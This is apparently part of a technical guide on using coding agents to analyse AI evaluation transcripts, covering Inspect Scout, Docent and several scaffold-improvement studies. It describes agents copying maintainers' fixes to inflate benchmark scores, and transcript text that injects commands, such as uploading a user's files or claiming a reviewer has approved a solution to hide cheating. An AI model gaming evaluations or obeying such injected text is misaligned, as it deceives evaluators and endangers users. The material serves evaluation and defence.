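Meridian Labs' *Inspect Skills* is a plugin with three skills for Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents. One helps the agent choose among the packages related to Inspect, including Inspect Scout. Another covers reading log files without running out of memory. The third covers monitoring evaluations in progress, including stalled runs, errors and orderly stops. None of the three is specifically for Scout, but SkillsMP, a directory of skills, lists a Scout skill with examples of scan jobs and result tables.

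A coding agent can use Scout without a special skill, because Scout's scanners are short Python functions and its jobs can be plain configuration files. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a job file specifies the transcripts, filter, scanners and model. Each scan's directory contains the configuration and errors along with the results, so a reviewer can reconstruct much of what the agent did. The user can review a scan before it starts through the coding agent's own permission prompts.

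Scout also lets the analyst attach human labels to a scan, so the agent can see how accurate the scanner is each time it revises the prompt. Because Scout can import Claude Code transcripts, an evaluator can also scan the sessions in which the coding agent did the analysis. A scanner could list every query the agent ran and flag those whose results the final report omits, which would help detect cherry-picking across plans.

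### From a finding to a rerun

A reading can suggest why a score is too high or too low, but testing the explanation requires new runs. For the date library, the full loop would be:

1. **Query.** Runs that opened the project history pass more often than the others.
2. **Hypothesis.** The history contains the maintainers' fixes, and agents copy them.
3. **Changed configuration.** The evaluator removes every entry that is later than the bug report.
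4. **Rerun.** The agent attempts all the tasks again, with and without the change.
5. **Comparison.** The evaluator compares the scores and checks the new transcripts for copying.

Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro went through most of these stages under a human researcher's direction. According to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), the audit covered 731 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 14 points lower when rerun without access to the fixes.

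The rerun helps estimate how many of the looked-up tasks the model could have solved without looking up the fix, which the reading could not show. If the original score was 70%, for instance, the 63% of successes that came from lookups would be worth 44 points. A drop of only 14 points would mean that the model could solve about two-thirds of those tasks on its own. Subtracting every copied success from the score would therefore have understated the model's ability.

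Docent's plans consist of queries, readings and notes, so they cover the first two stages but do not launch the new runs. In 2025, Meng and colleagues wrote that firm conclusions require experiments with new runs and that little infrastructure existed for them. When they reran InterCode, people chose what to change.

Since then, several groups have built systems in which an AI agent carries out the whole loop. Most of these systems aim to improve the scaffold, which their developers usually call the harness. In *Meta-Harness*, the best-documented example, a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier scaffolds, proposes new ones, and receives the logs of their test runs. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a similar loop that raised the pass rate of MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 42.2% to 53.9%. Other systems have only been proposed. *DENSE* (2026), for instance, suggests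 using its summaries of agents' attempts in broader self-improving systems, but its experiments kept the agent and the summarizing procedure fixed.

These loops are designed to raise a score, which can conflict with an evaluator's goal of checking whether the score is right. A loop run on the date library would find that successful agents had opened the project history, and might add the instruction "consult the history first" to the prompt. The agent would then score higher by exploiting the fault that the evaluator was looking for.

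### Do transcripts help more than scores?

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, tested how much the transcripts contribute. Their coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, worked in a folder with a record of every earlier scaffold and used ordinary search commands to choose what to read. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each new proposal. For the comparison, they used the smaller problem of improving a text classifier and varied what the coding agent received:

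| Information available | Median accuracy of proposed scaffolds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full transcripts | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The gap is large, and adding summaries to the scores hardly changed the median. But these scores come from the examples that guided the search. On separate test data, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected reached 48.6%, still 7.7 points better than the best hand-designed scaffold. They do not give test scores for the two restricted versions. Text classification also involves much shorter records than agent runs, so the result may not apply to a coding agent that must search millions of tokens.

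A stricter experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) had a large model write advice for a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, on customer-service decisions. In one condition, the large model read the small one's failed attempts. In the other, it followed the same procedure without seeing the attempts, but still learned which versions of its advice scored better. Mitra and Saluja registered the main comparison before opening the data.

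On 2,997 test decisions, the small model scored 70.3% without advice, 76.8% with advice written without using the failures, and 80.9% with advice based on them. Using the failures therefore added about 4 points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7). About 60% of the improvement came from trying different versions and keeping the better ones. Without the second condition, an analyst would have credited the transcripts with the whole gain of 10.5 points.

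Even those 4 points did not carry over to complete conversations on τ²-bench. The success rate was 82.9% without advice and 81.6% with it, and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3. The advice did reduce the mistake it was meant to prevent, changing the items before the address, from six conversations to zero, so an analyst who checked the logs only for that mistake would have concluded that the advice worked.

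Mitra and Saluja had told both writers the rules the small model was supposed to follow. The experiment therefore measures how well failures help a writer explain a known rule, and provides little evidence on whether they help it discover an unknown one. This could be one reason the effect is smaller than in *Meta-Harness*, where the coding agent also had more freedom because it could rewrite the program.

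Two other comparisons modestly favour detailed records. In *SelfSearch* (2026), removing earlier episode records lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2.1 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with DeepSeek. In *AgentAssemble* (2026), where agents assemble jointed 3D objects, an improver that received only overall scores did slightly worse than one that also received a diagnosis of each joint, a gap the paper calls suggestive given its sample size.

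The form of the record matters too. *DENSE* found that organized summaries of earlier attempts helped agents more than reflecting on the raw transcripts, by 3.4 to 13.9 points across four models. These summaries had a different purpose from those in *Meta-Harness*, whose result seems to contradict this one. *DENSE*'s summaries connected earlier exploration to the remaining goals for agents that were trying to complete tasks. The coding agent in *Meta-Harness* had to find faults in a program and could search the raw records for whatever it needed.

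A rubric can also help for a while and then mislead. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports that a system with a regularly updated rubric scored 53.7 on held-out tasks, compared with 45.8 for a version that worked directly from feedback and transcripts. Keeping the first rubric throughout was worse than having none, probably because it kept drawing attention to mistakes the agent no longer made.

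### Whether the improvements last

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to compare automatic scaffold improvement with a much simpler method on the same budget, attempting each task five times with the original scaffold. When the benchmark's tests could pick out a successful attempt, the simple method solved 82.0% of tasks and the evolving scaffolds solved 79.0%. When no tests were available and the model had to choose its own best attempt, the simple method scored 72.3%. The evolved scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% for a single attempt with the original.

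The comparison with tests is a little unfair to the improved scaffolds, because real work often comes without tests that can pick the right attempt out of five, whereas a better scaffold would help on the first attempt. Results on new tasks are therefore more relevant. Wang, Zhu and colleagues improved the scaffold on 45 tasks, selected a version on ten others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. With so few tasks, a real change of a few points would be hard to detect, but there is no sign of a large one.

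The same researchers found clear gains in unfamiliar video games. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of each game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. These games give frequent feedback and leave much room for improvement. The revised scaffold also has to work only for the game in progress, so the result does not show that the scaffold would help elsewhere.

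Improvements on some tasks often come with losses on others. *TransHarness* (2026) ran the original and improved versions of scaffolds on the same tasks. Self-Harness turned a failure into a success in 13.3% of the paired runs and a success into a failure in 13.0%, a net gain of 0.3 points. An analyst who read only the repaired failures would find many convincing examples of improvement, so the comparison at the end of the loop has to include runs that used to pass. In the same paper, Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks it had worked on and lost 4.1 on another benchmark. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) found that Self-Harness and Meta-Harness scored below the original scaffold in half of 24 comparisons.

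Testing changes one at a time seems to help. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), where every method used the same transcripts, changing one module at a time and validating each change gave higher accuracy than rewriting the whole scaffold at once, and used less than a quarter of the tokens per task. It also makes the logs easier to interpret, because an analyst can link a change in behaviour to a single edit. The coding agent in *Meta-Harness* adopted a similar approach during one search, after its first two proposals combined program repairs with new prompt wording and both did worse than the original. It identified the shared wording as a possible cause and tested the repairs separately.

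A higher average also doesn't mean that an agent can solve new kinds of tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave agents up to 64 attempts at each of 100 legal classification tasks. The original scaffold solved 53 tasks at least once. The improved one solved 56, gaining seven and losing four. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 points, 21 of which came from tasks the original could already solve sometimes. This is a real improvement for a company that needs reliable answers, but a safety evaluator would learn much less from it about what a model can do at all.

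Researchers can use transcripts to tell when a new scaffold does let an agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. In one question from the same study, the agent had to find an article about a film producer. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never retrieved the article in 128 attempts. The improved one searched for the producer's name and retrieved it in 125. From the transcripts, Kim and colleagues could identify the change that made the task solvable, which they could not have done from the scores alone.

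### Testing the same logs repeatedly

A coding agent can test many hypotheses in an afternoon, and some will appear true by chance. If an agent checks 20 behaviours that have no connection with success, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Selecting the best of many changed scaffolds can mistake a chance result for an improvement. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a scaffold whose score rose from 0.375 to 0.725 on four validation tasks, but the gain did not persist on a larger set. Mitra and Saluja selected a piece of advice that had seemed to add 4.9 points in a tool-use benchmark, but its estimated effect on new tasks was −0.3 points.

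The remedy is to keep some logs from the coding agent until it has settled on a hypothesis and a decision rule. In Docent, the evaluator can put these logs in a separate collection that the agent cannot access. The evaluator should divide the logs by task rather than by run, because two attempts at the same task often share the same faults. The evaluator should test the hypothesis on the reserved logs only once. If the agent revises the hypothesis after seeing the result, those logs are no longer held out.

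Reserved logs are enough to check a pattern in existing behaviour, but checking a new scaffold requires fresh runs on tasks that were not used to design it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to test the final one, partly because the benchmark was too small to divide. They checked the resulting scaffold for text copied from particular tasks. This would catch a stored answer, but not a general instruction like "consult the history first".

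### Shared blind spots

A model that analyzes its own transcripts may fail to recognize its mistakes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had each model attempt the tasks, summarize its own transcripts and revise its own scaffold. When GPT-5.4 had no tests to correct it, its score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Failure to recognize its own mistakes could explain the drop, but the other two models improved slightly, and the researchers did not try a different model as the analyst. METR found more direct evidence of the problem when it observed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

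As with any reader, the remedies are to add a second model from another developer and to have people check some of the runs, including ones the analyst considered harmless. AISI advises analysts to read at least a few transcripts by hand, even though language models can partly automate that stage.

The analyst and the subject can also depend on the same faulty grader. In Mitra and Saluja's tool-use experiment, two model-based reviewers audited the benchmark using only its own material and found clear defects in 146 of 240 test items, usually because the grader rejected a correct response. A loop that relies on such a grader may try to fix behaviour that was already correct. The researchers finalized the list of defects before they looked at any results, so they could not dismiss a test item because they disliked the outcome.

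### Transcript text as instructions

Much of a transcript consists of instructions meant for someone other than the model reading it, such as the system prompt, the task and any web pages the evaluated agent opened. Dubois and colleagues' scanner confused such instructions with its own and continued a hacking challenge. The same confusion is more dangerous in a coding agent, which can run commands. If a web page in a transcript contained an instruction to upload the user's files, a coding agent reading it in auto-approval mode could upload them without asking anyone.

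One remedy is to isolate the agent that does the analysis. Willison (2026) describes running a coding agent's code in a separate sandbox. The user can list the internet hosts that the code may contact, and another component adds passwords to approved requests, so the agent never holds the passwords. For log analysis, the list could contain only the log database and the model provider. The database account should also be read-only, since a coding agent with general access to Docent could do more than a DQL query allows.

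Evaluators can also keep most of the text away from the coding agent. A reader without tools can judge the transcripts and give the coding agent only the labels "yes", "no" or "unclear". The coding agent should receive free-text explanations only if it needs them, because an explanation, unlike these labels, could contain a command.

Neither measure stops text in a transcript from changing the label itself. An agent that expects an automated reader could write that a reviewer has already approved its solution. To test for this, an evaluator can add such a sentence to copies of transcripts with known labels and count how many of the reader's answers change. If the reader's answer changes to "no" for ten of 50 confirmed cases of cheating, anyone who can write to the transcript can sometimes hide cheating from that reader, and the evaluator should check its "no" answers against the tool calls.
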